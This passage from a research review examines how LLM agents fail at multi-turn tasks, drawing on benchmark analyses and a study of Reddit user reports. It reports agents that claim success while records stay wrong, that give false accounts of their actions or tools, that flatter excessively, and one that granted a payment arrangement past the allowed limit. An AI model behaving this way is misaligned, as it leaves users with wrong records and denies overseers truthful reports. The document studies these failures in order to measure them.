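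It is unclear whether better step credit would improve consistency further. The earlier results for GiGPO, ECHO and DM-PRM are average success rates. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) compares models trained with GRPO, GiGPO and PPO with their untrained versions, and finds that the trained models stay ahead as the number of attempts grows. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) reports a similar advantage for its own credit method with up to 128 attempts. Both results are for pass@k, which can improve even when pass^k does not.

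A direct test would be to train the same model with GRPO and with a step-credit method, then run both agents many times on each task. If step credit mainly removes random tool-call errors, the number of tasks passed on every run should rise. If it corrects systematic plan errors, the number passed at least once should rise as well. Average success alone can't distinguish these effects. Consistent behaviour isn't always good, since an agent caught in the echo trap may reliably repeat its mistakes.

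### Tool calls that look correct

ThinkingBox grades the records an agent leaves behind. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of an agent that told a traveller it had added a request for a quiet room when the booking field was still empty. Each attempt starts from the same records, and a simulated user supplies details when asked. A program then compares the final database with the expected one, regardless of the steps the agent took. Thirty tasks also require the final message to meet a condition, such as not disclosing confidential information.

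Li and colleagues examined 121,680 attempts by 12 models, of which 79,853 failed. In 67.2% of the failures, the agent had made at least one call that changes records, received no error from its last tool call and ended with a message that signalled completion. The database was wrong in 98.95% of the failures. Li and colleagues don't report how many failures fit both descriptions, but at least 66.2% must have, or 43% of all attempts. In a log of these attempts, the agent would appear to have finished the job.

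A single failure could involve more than one kind of database error. A field had the wrong value in 77.6% of failures, the agent had made an unwanted change in 43.3%, and a required change was missing in 25.4%.

In one insurance case, a customer asked for more time to pay. The agent read in the account that the customer had already had two payment arrangements in 12 months, the maximum allowed, but granted a third anyway. Every tool call worked, so the error was in the agent's decision to grant the arrangement.

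Li and colleagues label such cases "wrong state update", which accounts for 10.3% of failures on average across models. "Tool usage" accounts for 79.9%, but that label takes priority whenever the agent fails to recover from a tool error or an unsuccessful search, so this doesn't mean that four fifths of failures began with a bad call.

In one such case, an employee with read-only access to a system needed permission to edit. The agent tried to grant it, but the tool returned an error saying that the employee already had access. The agent should have removed the old permission first, but it reported success without doing so. The run therefore included both a tool error and a failure by the agent to plan the necessary steps.

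### What users report

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, looked at failures outside benchmarks. The team, from Georgia Tech and Microsoft, collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities and used an LLM to find 6,623 reports of agents handling a task in ways the user didn't expect. They sorted the reports into 23 categories, including these:

| Category | What the agent did | Share of reports |
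|---|---|---|
| Unbounded or idle execution | Kept running without making progress | 15.4% |
| Execution deviation | Departed from the agreed plan | 11.5% |
| Execution misrepresentation | Gave a false account of its actions | 10.3% |
| Tooling misrepresentation | Gave a false account of the tools it had | 3.1% |
| Planning failure | Made a plan the user didn't expect, such as a needlessly complicated one | 1.8% |

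The apparently low rate of planning failures here is a poor measure of how often a wrong plan makes an agent fail, because Mittal and colleagues excluded cases in which the problem, such as a coding task, was beyond the agent's ability. They also have no category for a call with the wrong tool or wrong arguments. A user who sees only the wrong result may not know which of these happened.

People are also more likely to post about unusual or annoying failures, and nobody knows how many tasks the users gave their agents. To check how common the failures were, the team surveyed 73 experienced users, showing each one descriptions of five categories. The share of participants who had experienced a category was almost unrelated to its number of Reddit reports (the rank correlation was 0.03). For example, 13 of the 16 participants asked about excessive flattery or apology had experienced it, but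 it made up only 1.3% of the reports. The survey's estimates are rough because only 14 to 17 people rated each category.

Participants generally thought the more serious kinds of failure would be harder to notice. So although user reports help find kinds of failure that a benchmark lacks, they probably miss many cases like the empty booking field.

A company's production logs can include every attempt, which gives the total number of attempts. But the logs often don't show which attempts failed, because an agent can produce a wrong result without any error message, as Huo and colleagues note. They also usually contain only one attempt at each request. The company could estimate the failure rate by checking a random sample of attempts against its actual records, then rerun the failed requests in a copy of the system to find out which failures repeat.
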